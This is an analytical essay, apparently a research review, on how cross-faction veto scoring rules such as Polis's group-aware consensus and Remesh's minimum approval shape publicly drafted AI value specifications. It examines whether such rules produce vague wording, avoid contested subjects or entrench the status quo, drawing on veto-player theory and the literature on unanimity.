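# Do Cross-Faction Veto Rules Make AI Value Specifications Blander or More Biased Toward the Status Quo?

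## Value specifications and the veto of opinion groups

A value specification is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide an AI model. Examples include Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written for its Claude models, and the Model Spec from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Companies have mostly written these documents themselves. Some newer projects instead draft principles from public votes and accept a principle only if every opinion group among the participants supports it. Under this cross-faction veto rule, one group can block a principle by withholding enough support, however many participants want it.

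Such a rule protects small groups from large ones. It may also fill the specification with platitudes, make it avoid subjects people argue about, or leave the model's behavior unchanged. Critics tend to call all three problems "bland", although any one could occur without the others.

### How a written principle reaches the model

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two stages of Constitutional AI, the original technique for training on such a document. Developers first have the model revise its answers using excerpts from the constitution, and train it on the revised versions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which an AI system rates the model's answers against the constitution and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. In the older approach, people compare answers directly, and the values that steer the model are implicit in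 their many separate choices. Public drafting is conceivable with a constitution because anyone can read it and argue with it.

Anthropic says Claude now also uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the section "Assume best intentions", the model should write the plan, and a reply that first raises ethical questions for the user to settle violates the Spec. If a developer used this principle in the reinforcement stage described above, the AI judge would rate the plan above that reply, and after many such comparisons the model would lecture users less.

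A specification only loosely determines how a model behaves. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec, including that training can lag behind a revision and that a model can generalize in unintended ways. A model also answers questions on subjects its specification never mentions. So if a principle is rejected, the model will still behave in some way on that subject. That behavior is the default outcome, which is what applies if no proposal passes.

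The default depends on the project. For a company revising its specification, the default is the existing text. For a new model without a specification, it is whatever the model does without training on the principle in question. Beltoft and colleagues write about national models, which a country builds for its own population, and use Denmark as their example. They warn that without a deliberate constitution, such a model would at best inherit the norms of the leading AI companies.

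### Why ask the public, and why distrust its majority

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give two reasons for looking beyond the developer when choosing a model's values: language models tend to express the values of a limited slice of society, and the people a system harms are well placed to recognize the harm. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. It adds that users can personalize a model somewhat, but that its defaults remain powerful.

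*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers two ways public control might produce better results. People might be better off under rules they had a say in, or a large group might judge better than a few experts. Defenders of either claim still have to show that the benefit is achievable in AI alignment and that rule by experts could not deliver it too. The claim about judgment often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters decide independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance that the majority picks the correct option approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Because the theorem supports majority voting, a developer who uses it to justify public input would need a different argument for a veto.

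The argument for a veto comes from the fear that a larger opinion group will repeatedly outvote a smaller one. An opinion group is a set of participants who vote similarly on many statements. A clustering algorithm usually finds the groups from the votes alone, so nobody has to declare a party or a religion. Suppose 1,000 people vote on proposed principles and fall into two groups, one of 700 and one of 300. One proposal would have the model refuse to write jokes about religion, and 630 people in the larger group and 30 in the smaller group approve it. Total approval is 66 percent, so the proposal passes under majority rule. If the groups split the same way on forty proposals, the larger group gets its way on all of them.

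Political theorists have long worried about this. Alexis de Tocqueville, quoted in Democracy Web's *Majority Rule, Minority Rights*, asks why a majority should be above suspicion if a single person with absolute power may misuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy distinguishes majority tyranny from the problem of persistent minorities, who lose every vote. The two often occur together, but a majority can sincerely try to treat a minority well and still never agree with it on what good treatment is. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* argues that the usual case for majority rule rests on a view of power that mistakenly leaves out the power of numbers and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face.

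The worry is greater for an AI model in one respect. Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the chosen principles govern the model in all cases, even for users who disagreed with some or all of them. A defeated party can hope to win the next election, but people who lose a public consultation about a chatbot have to wait until the developer chooses to hold another.

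The remedy is also old. In *A Disquisition on Government*, John C. Calhoun distinguished a numerical majority, which is counted across the whole community, from a concurrent majority, which requires every major interest to consent through its own majority. Calhoun thought that only a concurrent majority stops one interest from using government to enrich itself at the expense of the rest.

*Community Models*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, applies much the same reasoning to AI. It uses a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' approval rates together. A statement fails if one group strongly dissents, even when most people support it, so 51 percent can't overrule 49 percent. Huang and colleagues chose the same score for the 2023 experiment, partly to protect against the "tyranny of the majority". In the invented vote above, the rule on religious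 jokes would fail because only a tenth of the smaller group wants it.

A group veto is a compromise between majority rule and unanimity. If nobody should live under a rule they reject, every individual has to agree, which rarely happens on major questions. Agreement is far more likely when two or three groups hold the veto instead of a thousand people, but a group can then approve a principle over the objections of some of its own members.

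Calhoun defended slavery, and the interest he most wanted to protect was that of the slaveholding South. *When Should the Majority Rule?* argues that some limits on majorities are essential to liberal democracy, but that special protections for powerful minorities can distort political competition and undermine democratic legitimacy. A veto rule does not distinguish between the two. A group can also use a veto to block a new principle but not to remove an existing arrangement it dislikes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, democratic theorists generally hold that only majority rule is neutral between the alternatives, and that unanimity and supermajority rules tend to favor the status quo.

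### Three hypotheses about what a veto does

"Blandness" covers two separate things, vague wording and uncontroversial content. Status-quo bias is a further matter: it is a rule's tendency to leave the existing arrangement in place even when most people prefer a change. The charge against cross-faction vetoes therefore breaks into three hypotheses. Compared with the principles that a majority would approve, those that survive a veto

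- use vaguer wording (the wording hypothesis),
- cover less contested subjects (the subject hypothesis), or
- stay closer to the default outcome (the default hypothesis).

The wording hypothesis needs a definition of "vague" that does not depend on how a sentence sounds. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity as the degree to which readers disagree about how a text applies to concrete cases. In one example, a classroom rule says that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The rule does not address this use or clearly forbid it, but readers may hesitate to call it permitted. Under this definition, a decisive-sounding rule can be ambiguous, and a broad principle is unambiguous if everyone applies it the same way.

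We can expect vagueness under a veto because vague wording lets each group read its own views into the text and postpone the disagreement until someone has to apply it. The Collective Intelligence Project noticed in its work with local communities that people readily agree on "be fair" but find it much harder to define what fairness means in an AI's behavior. Professionals write vague sentences too. OpenAI says readers could interpret a line from its own Spec, "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", in many different ways.

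How much this would matter is disputed. Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles with explanations over specific rules, because rules can work badly in unforeseen situations, but it keeps bright lines for a few high-stakes behaviors. OpenAI objects to the extreme case, in which the only rule is "be helpful and safe", because people then have nothing to debate and the model makes all the decisions.

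A few invented principles show how wording, subject and distance from the default can vary independently. The examples use a hypothetical model that already condemns slavery, lays out both sides when asked about abortion, and answers questions about medicines without naming a source.

| Invented principle | Wording | Subject | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never endorse slavery. | Precise | Uncontroversial | None |
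| Be fair. | Vague | Anything, contested or not | Depends on the reading |
| Name a source for every claim about a medicine. | Precise | Uncontroversial | Large |
| On abortion, give the main positions and recommend none. | Precise | Contested | None |
| On abortion, show proper respect for life. | Vague | Contested | Depends on the reading |

A specification full of rules like the one about slavery would be dull but clear. The rule about medicines is precise, every group might well like it, and it would change the model's behavior many times a day. If a veto let through mostly rules like that, the subject hypothesis would hold and the other two would fail. The precise rule on abortion addresses one of the most divisive subjects but changes nothing, so a specification made of such rules would be clear and cover contested subjects, but would entirely preserve the status quo.

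The hypotheses can still be connected. If every group approves "be fair" and the model then behaves as it did before, the vague wording may have helped preserve the default. A researcher can examine that causal claim only after measuring the wording and the behavior separately.

### What to compare a veto with

A list of platitudes that passed a veto is weak evidence that the veto made the list bland, because the participants may have proposed only platitudes. Majority rule would then have produced the same list. The natural comparison is therefore with majority rule, applied to the same proposals and votes. The proposals that matter most are those for which the two rules give different results, especially those that a majority accepts and the veto blocks.

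To test the wording hypothesis, we should check whether these vetoed proposals are more precise than the ones that passed, comparing proposals on the same subject where possible. If people write more precisely about abortion than about politeness, a veto that removes abortion proposals will make the remaining list vaguer on average, even if no group objected to precision.

A test of the subject hypothesis can be circular, because any principle that passes a veto is uncontroversial in the trivial sense that every group approved it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of how controversial the subject is, such as how sharply the groups split on other proposals about it. Beltoft and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which they would count a provision as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency rather than just to scattered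 individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

Researchers cannot test the default hypothesis with votes alone, because votes do not show what the model does now. If they also had a record of that behavior, they could count the changes that a majority wanted and see how many of them each rule allows. The test must consider what the majority wants, because a rule that leaves the model unchanged shows no bias if most people are content with the model as it is.

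Differences in strictness can confound all of these comparisons. If majority rule passes 150 proposals and the veto passes 50, some of the difference between the lists may come from the higher bar, and a strict supermajority rule without group vetoes might have had the same effect. Comparing the 50 proposals with the highest total support to the 50 with the broadest support across groups removes that explanation.

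Even a careful comparison of this kind shows only how the two rules choose among existing proposals. People who know that a rival group must approve their text may soften it before anyone votes, so both rules would be choosing from proposals the veto had already shaped. To detect this effect, researchers would have to tell some drafters that a majority will decide and others that every group must agree, then compare what they write.

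## How rules that require every group's approval select principles

The 2023 experiment with American voters and the Community Models project both gathered their votes on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. An organizer posts a topic and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to others. When the topic is how an AI model should behave, each statement is a proposed principle. Polis limits statements to 140 characters, which leaves little room for definitions or exceptions, whatever voting rule is later used to select principles.

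### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the platform finds its opinion groups. The calculation starts from a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Polis leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the statement's average vote. If 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass, each remaining participant who never saw it gets 0.4 in that column.

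With 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Polis reduces this to a flat map using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which participants differ most, and keeps the top two. People who vote alike land near each other. Because the filled-in averages pull people with few votes toward the center, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the center by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements, this doubles the distance.

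Polis then divides the map using k-means clustering, which places one center point per group, assigns each participant to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps. (To save computation, Polis first bundles people into as many as 100 tiny clusters and groups those.) Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how far they are from the others. Polis recalculates as votes arrive, but to stop the map from flickering, it changes the number of groups only after the new number has come out best four times in a row.

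### Multiplying the approval rates

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates the approval rate of each statement in each group:

approval rate = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 mean that a statement nobody has voted on starts at one half. Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies these rates:

GAC = rate in group 1 × rate in group 2 × … × rate in the last group

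The score runs from 0 to 1. Passes count among "all votes", so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. A group can therefore keep out a principle that it merely finds confusing or irrelevant. Sparse voting also lowers the score. If only four people in each of two groups have voted on a principle and all eight approve, its score is 5/6 × 5/6, or 0.69.

The table shows the effect of the product for two groups with 65 and 35 percent of the participants, close to the split in the American experiment. A principle passes if its GAC is at least 0.723, the lowest score of any principle in that experiment's constitution. The table leaves out the added 1 and 2 because they hardly matter with enough votes.

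| Principle | Larger group | Smaller group | Total support | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 85% | 0.675 | Fails |
| B | 84% | 88% | 85% | 0.739 | Passes |
| C | 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.720 | Fails |
| D | 73% | 100% | 82% | 0.730 | Passes |

Principles A and B have almost the same total support, but only the one with even support across groups passes. C fails even though nine in ten participants approve of it, because 28 percent of the smaller group, less than a tenth of all participants, withheld approval. D passes with noticeably less total support than C. Because no approval rate can exceed 100 percent, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3 percent approval in every group, which is well above a majority.

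The same pass mark becomes harder to reach as the number of groups grows, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. If all groups approve equally, two groups need about 85 percent approval each, three need 90, four need 92 and five need 94. A principle with 88 percent approval in every group would pass with two groups but fail with three. A developer could avoid this by using the geometric mean of the approval rates, but the standard GAC score uses their product. *Community by Design* (2025) calls the product useful but "largely ad hoc", in contrast to the statistical model behind Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X.

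### Taking the lowest rate

Remesh, a commercial platform for large text-based discussions, offers a simpler way to require every group's approval. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used it to write guidelines for AI assistants, and scored each response by its approval rate in the least favorable group:

bridging agreement = the lowest of the groups' approval rates

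Principle A in the table scores 0.75 under this rule and would clear a pass mark of 0.723, which it missed under GAC. The minimum of the groups' approval rates is never lower than their product, so the same pass mark is easier to meet. The minimum also depends only on the lowest rate. If the smaller group stays at 75 percent, raising the larger group's approval from 76 percent to 100 leaves the minimum at 0.75 but raises GAC from 0.57 to 0.75.

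Konya and colleagues fixed the groups beforehand by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, rather than looking for opinion groups in the votes. This made 19 overlapping segments in their final evaluation. Multiplying the segments' approval rates would be useless here, because if every segment approved at 80 percent, the product would be about 0.014, while the minimum would be 0.80. Adding groups that approve as much as the others leaves the minimum unchanged, but it can fall if a new division reveals a less favorable group.

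The process ran three times with the American public, producing policies on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Each run involved at least 1,500 people, and Remesh estimated the missing votes with a machine-learning model. GPT-4 turned the responses with the highest minimum approval across segments into 30 to 40 draft clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15. Experts and a second public panel then suggested revisions, and about 1,000 people voted on the result. Overall support for the three policies was 75 to 81 percent, and no segment's support fell below 70 percent. On vaccines, 87 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported the guidelines.

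These results are encouraging about contested subjects, but they are weak evidence about the minimum rule. The rule selected material for drafting, and no finished clause had to win a set level of approval in every group. Some of the precision also came from outside the vote. A draft on medical advice referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. After doctors objected, the facilitators added a clause that ranks sources from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. In the final vote, 64 percent supported that clause, one of the lowest figures for any clause in the policy.

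Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum does not account for group size and depends entirely on the group that approves least. It also does not help when a decision is unavoidable and no consensus exists, and for such cases they suggest simply counting approvals.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the minimum to measure consensus in a whole list of opinions. It finds each opinion's lowest approval rate among political groups, then scores the list by the highest of these rates. A single platitude popular with every group is therefore enough to give a list a high score, even if every other opinion on it is partisan. This would make the measure a poor test of a value specification, where every principle counts.

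### Pass marks and quotas

Neither the product nor the minimum determines how many principles are accepted. A developer can set a pass mark and accept every principle that reaches it, or set a quota and accept the top-ranked principles until the list is full. In its public account of the 2023 experiment, Anthropic says it kept the statements that passed a threshold, but the research paper describes a quota, and 0.723 is the score at which the list was full.

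A pass mark can leave the specification empty. Suppose no proposal gets more than 80 percent approval in either of two groups. The highest possible GAC is then 0.64. With a pass mark of 0.723, no proposal is accepted, even if four in five participants support every one, and the default outcome applies on every subject. The default hypothesis is most plausible in this kind of deadlock.

A quota always produces a full list because it keeps taking the next principle in the ranking, even when support is weak. If a developer wants 50 principles and only 20 have strong support in every group, the other 30 will lack that support. Some may be vague, but others may be divisive. A principle with 100 percent approval in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.40, and it is included if too few principles score higher. The smaller group can then lower a principle's rank but can no longer veto it.

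Platitudes also do more damage under a quota than under a pass mark. Suppose that participants add 30 pleasantries on different themes, each scoring 0.90, to a list of 50 more specific principles scoring around 0.75. Under a pass mark of 0.723, the specification grows to 80 principles and becomes more tedious to read. Under a quota of 50, the pleasantries replace 30 of the specific principles. Near-duplicates would take up places in the same way, which is one reason to count distinct ideas instead of statements, as Huang and colleagues did. Their data suggest that the cut-off matters a great deal. The median GAC was 0.70, just below the lowest accepted score, so a small change in the quota would have admitted or removed many statements.

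The Collective Intelligence Project describes Community Models as using a pass mark, not a quota. Its partners include Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian social media influencers, and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison terms. The project does not retrain a model on the resulting constitution. Instead, the model consults the constitution for each question, drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it. Visitors to the project's *Community Model Library* can chat with several of these assistants, including one based on the 2023 American constitution.

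Under the Second Life Project's constitution, the model must always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. This departs from the standard advice, which the Collective Intelligence Project says often puts former prisoners at risk. So a precise principle that changes what a model does can pass even when every group must approve it. However, people who share a predicament probably disagree less about it than the general public would, and their opinion groups may not differ on much of importance. Members of all three communities also made limited use of their chatbots afterwards.

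Both ways of cutting the list are limited because they consider each principle separately. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up because he saw no substantive connection between the statements it presented as consensus. Connor argues that Polis turns consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. When principles for a value specification are scored separately, two can both score well and still conflict. The groups also cannot trade, with one accepting a principle it dislikes in return for one it wants.

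### Who gets a veto

Defining the groups is the most consequential step because it determines whose refusal counts. If the groups are demographic, Republicans or people over 55 can have a veto even if they disagree among themselves about AI. Clustering people who vote alike instead gives vetoes to groups whose members may have nothing else in common.

Polis always reports between two and five groups. Even a public without any real division therefore gets at least two, each with a veto, and a sixth faction has to share a group with people it disagrees with. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 119 Polis conversations and found that about three quarters of those with a recorded count had two groups. He then recalculated the number from the final votes, without the starting points that Polis carries over from one calculation to the next. The new count matched the reported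 one in only 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not regard the new counts as more correct. But the same votes can support either two groups or three, and with a fixed GAC pass mark, moving from two to three raises the approval needed from each group by about five percentage points.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, measured how the choice of groups affects the scores. They calculated GAC in two ways for a Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they used the groups Polis had reported, they reproduced its scores almost exactly. When they used groups from their own version of the clustering, the overall ranking stayed similar, but one statement's score moved by 0.565, more than half of the scale.

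They also tried GAC on data with no missing votes, from experiments in which French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of. In the 2007 data, from 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, 47 percent approved of the centrist François Bayrou, whose supporters came from across the political range. A rule with a group veto is supposed to find candidates like Bayrou, but GAC ranked him 11th. It put Arlette Laguiller first, with 43 percent approval and more concentrated support. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular clusters the method happened to find. The failure is not typical, since GAC ranked Bayrou second of 16 in the 2002 data, and its rankings in three smaller datasets were close to those of the paper's proposed alternatives.

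Using the same votes to draw the groups and to score the principles also makes it hardest for principles to pass when they concern the disputes that define the groups. If half the participants approve a principle, and approval is unrelated to their other opinions, it will be about 50 percent in each of two groups and GAC will be 0.25. If the principle concerns the main dispute in the conversation, the clustering will tend to put its supporters in one group and its opponents in the other. Approval might then be 95 percent in one group and 5 percent in the other, for a score below 0.05. This effect follows from the method and gives some support to the subject hypothesis, but it does not show how many worthwhile principles a given specification loses.

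Missing votes also make GAC less reliable. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data and checked how well each measure could still recover its original ranking. When they deleted votes at random, GAC did noticeably worse once fewer than half remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statement to show next, GAC at low voting rates produced rankings that tended to run opposite to the original. Across the Polis datasets in a public library of voting data, the median share of possible votes observed is 15.5 percent. In the American experiment, the share was at most 14 percent, since 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes and 275 statements remained after moderation. This doesn't show that the experiment's ranking was wrong, but small differences in GAC near the cut-off deserve little trust.

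Which statements participants see also matters before any group has exercised a veto. Polis is normally more likely to show statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. According to Gelauff, a statement with ten agree votes has 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes, other things being equal, and after 30 votes the ratio is 961. An unpopular proposal may therefore get few chances to recover from a bad start. In the conversations he studied, 82 percent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. He cannot say how much of this the weighting caused, but a programming error switched it off between March 2025 and July 2026, so comparing conversations from that period with others might show its effect. Comparing majority rule with a rule that requires every group's approval on Polis data does not reveal this influence, because both rules would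 use the same votes.

Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether the standard methods are suitable at all. The flat map is meant to lose as little information as possible, and the clustering is meant to make compact groups. Neither guarantees that the result represents the participants fairly, and the paper lists fair versions of both steps as open problems.

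### Scoring without fixed groups

Blair and colleagues score a principle across many divisions of the public instead of relying on one. For each statement in the conversation, they split the participants into those who approve it and those who do not. They measure how well the principle does across each split and average the results.

Polis and Remesh imply different meanings of "broad support", which lead to different ways of scoring a single split. Take 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a principle that 60 of them approve. The minimum of the two groups' approval rates is highest when the rates are equal, which means 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller approve. The product of the rates is highest when 30 people from each group approve. That split scores 0.43, against 0.36 for equal rates, although fewer than half of the larger group approve.

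Pairwise disagreement, the first of the two measures they propose, follows the logic of the product. It counts the pairs of supporters who come from opposite sides of a split. There are 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs in the even case and 42 × 18 = 756 in the proportional one. Averaged over all splits, this is equivalent to asking how often two supporters of a principle disagree about other statements. For a split with a share w of the participants on one side, and approval rates a₁ and a₂ on the two sides, the score is

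pairwise disagreement = 4 × (w × a₁) × ((1 − w) × a₂)

The p-mean takes the side of proportionality. It is an adjustable average of the two approval rates:

p-mean = (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the score is total support. As p falls, the less favorable side counts for more, and at minus infinity the score is the lower of the two rates, as on Remesh. By setting p, a developer can choose a point between majority rule and a strict minimum.

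Both measures put Bayrou first in the 2007 data, and both remained much more stable than GAC when votes were missing, but they may not produce a less bland specification. Blair and colleagues applied all three to a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. The top statement under GAC was a worry that customers would face higher prices and spend less. Under the p-mean, it was a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage. The top statement under pairwise disagreement had the most support, 72 percent, and began "Something needs to be done to address income inequality". One conversation is weak evidence, but the loosest of the three statements won under one of the newer measures, so replacing GAC does not by itself remove the advantage of loose wording.

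Averaging also weakens the veto. Suppose 30 people in 100 reject a principle and the other 70 approve it. The 30 vote as a bloc against everyone else on 20 of 100 statements, and the other 80 statements split the public evenly in ways unrelated to the bloc. If Polis identified the bloc as a group, GAC would be close to zero. The p-mean at its strictest setting gives the principle 0 on the 20 splits that isolate the bloc and 0.70 on the other 80, for an average of 0.56. That is nearly as high as the 0.60 a principle would get if 60 percent of people on each side of every split approved it. A minority that differs from the majority on only a few subjects therefore has little protection on those subjects, unless the developer gives the relevant splits more weight.

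## Why vetoes protect existing policy in theory

The most influential theory of how vetoes affect policy change comes from George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). It centers on the veto player, a person or group whose agreement is required to change policy. In the United States, the Constitution makes the president and both chambers of Congress veto players. In a coalition government, each party is a veto player because the government needs its votes. When a value specification needs the approval of every opinion group, each group is a veto player too.

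### The winset

Tsebelis treats policies as points in a space. In one example, three legislators choose the sizes of the defense and social security budgets, so each pair of budgets is a point on a plane. Each legislator has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The winset is the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo under a voting rule. If two of the three legislators can pass a budget, some proposal can defeat any status quo, unless the three ideal points fall on a straight line. If all three must agree, the winset contains only points that are closer to all three ideal points than the status quo is, and there may be no such points.

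Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how easily policy can change. A small winset allows only small changes, and players may not bother with those if making any change takes effort.

Adding a veto player can only shrink the winset or leave it unchanged. If a fourth veto player joins three others, any proposal that passes must still satisfy the original three, so it was already in their winset.

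Policy cannot change when the winset is empty. The unanimity core is the set of policies that cannot be changed when every player must agree, because any move away from them would make at least one player worse off. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis applies this to the United States by placing the status quo inside the triangle formed by the ideal points of the House, the Senate and the president. No change would be possible if each chamber acted like a single person, but small changes may still pass because each chamber's members have different views. Tsebelis thinks this explains why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller reforms later succeeded.

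### Three groups and one setting

Suppose a number from 0 to 100 describes how cautious a model is. At 0 the model helps with every request, and at 100 it refuses any request with a conceivable risk. Three opinion groups of equal size want the setting at 20, 40 and 80, and each group prefers whichever of two settings is closer to its ideal.

If the current setting is 30, the group at 20 will accept only a setting between 10 and 30, and the group at 40 only one between 30 and 50. These ranges don't overlap, so under unanimity nothing can replace 30. Under majority rule, the groups at 40 and 80 could agree on anything between 30 and 50.

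If the current setting is 10, all three groups want more caution. The group at 20 will accept anything between 10 and 30, since 30 is as far from its ideal as 10 is. The other two would go further, but they need its consent. If a fourth group with an ideal of 12 joins, the range that every group will accept shrinks to between 10 and 14.

| Current setting | Two of the three groups would accept | All three would accept | All four would accept, with a group at 12 |
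|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 14 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 70 to 90 | 70 to 90 |

With three groups, the unanimity core runs from 20 to 80. A veto protects a status quo within that range, even if two of the three groups want to move it in the same direction. It does not protect a setting that every group considers too low or too high. If a model is so cautious that it won't state the normal dose of a common painkiller, and every group finds this absurd, a veto doesn't prevent a fix, but it does limit how far the fix can go. From a setting of 10, majority rule could reach the middle group's ideal of 40 in one step, while a unanimous change has to stop short of 30.

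Vetoes protect existing policy, whatever its direction. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) expects countries with many veto players to keep their deficits high if they are already high, as in Italy, and low if they are already low, as in Switzerland. A group veto likewise does not inherently favor cautious or permissive models. Tsebelis does not consider stability good or bad in itself. People who like the status quo want institutions that preserve it, and such institutions are much more attractive when civil rights are already secure than when a small minority controls the government.

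Adding a group with a veto does not always make the status quo harder to change. Under unanimity, a fourth group that wanted a setting of 50 would change nothing, because a group between 20 and 80 would also prefer any proposal that the groups at 20 and 80 both prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The GAC score is stricter than the theory, because even a moderate group that would never have blocked anything alone lowers the product.

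In Tsebelis's theory, a group that decides by majority behaves roughly like one person near its center, and disagreement among its members tends to make policy easier to change. But the pass mark from the American experiment requires at least 72.3 percent approval within every opinion group, and with a bar that high, internal disagreement helps the status quo. For example, a group whose members' ideals are spread evenly from 20 to 60 would, if it decided by majority, support moving any other setting toward 40. If it needs 72.3 percent, it cannot agree to move a setting between about 31 and 49 in either direction, even before any other group votes.

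The theory assumes that players compare each proposal with the status quo. On Polis, participants only agree or disagree with a statement, and they need not know how the model behaves now. Someone whose ideal caution level is 40 might reject a principle that sets it at 25, even though 25 is closer to that ideal than the current setting of 10. If the current setting were already 40, the same person might unknowingly approve a worse setting of 35 because it sounds reasonable. The ranges in the table are therefore only a guide to how people would vote.

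### The case for unanimity and Rae's reply

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side they will be on in later decisions. They weigh both external costs (the losses a person suffers from other people's decisions) and decision-making costs (the time and effort it takes to agree).

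One of Buchanan and Tullock's examples is a group of landowners who drill into the same underground pool of oil. The owners could all gain from a limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with unusually modern equipment may have to accept limits that suit everyone else. Only unanimity assures every owner that no collective decision will make them worse off. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

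Buchanan and Tullock argue that compensation can keep vetoes from blocking every change. Suppose a factory's smoke bothers its neighbors. The factory's owners would veto a rule that made them clean it up at their own expense, but they might accept one that taxed the neighbors to pay for the cleaning equipment. If clean air is worth more to the neighbors than the equipment costs, there is a deal that everyone prefers to the smoke. If no such deal exists even when bargaining takes no time or effort, they hold that there was no real external cost to remove.

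Agreement becomes much harder to reach as more people have to consent. *The Calculus of Consent* treats this difficulty as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. People might unanimously agree to settle some matters by majority vote, but majority rule would then be a practical measure with no special moral standing.

This argument supports a group veto more strongly as a general rule for a long series of decisions than as a way to settle any one of them. People who don't know which future votes they will lose have a reason to want the protection of a veto. But by the time participants vote on how a model should discuss abortion, most know which side they are on, and some will use their veto simply to win.

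Douglas Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that nobody can protect everyone from policies they reject, as unanimity is meant to do. Leaving a policy alone is as much a choice as changing it. If one person wants a change and another opposes it, one of them must live under a policy they reject. Unanimity always favors the one who opposes the change. Rae remarks that a unanimity rule would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if someone else's sick child needed food.

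Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, separate two complaints within this objection. The first is that unanimity and supermajority rules treat the alternatives unequally. Suppose five people vote under a two-thirds rule, three for a change and two for the status quo. The status quo survives with two votes, but if everyone switched sides, the change would have two votes and fail. The second complaint is that such rules treat people unequally, because those who prefer the status quo have more power over the result.

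Munger and Vanberg take both complaints seriously, but they defend Buchanan by asking what, if not agreement, decides which changes are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that anyone could supply a standard independent of agreement, and thought social scientists who tried were only imposing their own values. Another argument for protecting existing rules is that people need stable rules to predict what others will do.

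These defenses are weaker for a company's value specification than for a national constitution. The public did not agree to the specification, and people have had little time to arrange their lives around a document that the company regularly revises. Buchanan's question is still difficult, because a developer who lets a majority overrule a group needs some reason, other than the majority's size, to think the new principle is better.

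The default also doesn't have to be the existing policy. Rae describes a proposal by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, under which public spending would need unanimous consent to continue as well as to grow. Supporters of a program would then have to persuade everyone else to keep it. Rae thinks Calhoun wanted something similar, since the South objected to existing federal tariffs, which a veto over new laws alone would have left in place. Similarly, a developer could make every principle expire unless all groups renewed it, and any group could then remove a principle by refusing to renew it. That rule alone doesn't specify what the model would do after a principle expired.

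Vetoes protect existing policy most when a single person can refuse indefinitely. Flater (2024) writes in *Measuring social consensus* that if consensus means unanimity, a defender of the status quo has "the power of a dictator". Under GAC, no participant has that power alone, but in a small group a determined minority can have it together.

### Who writes the proposals

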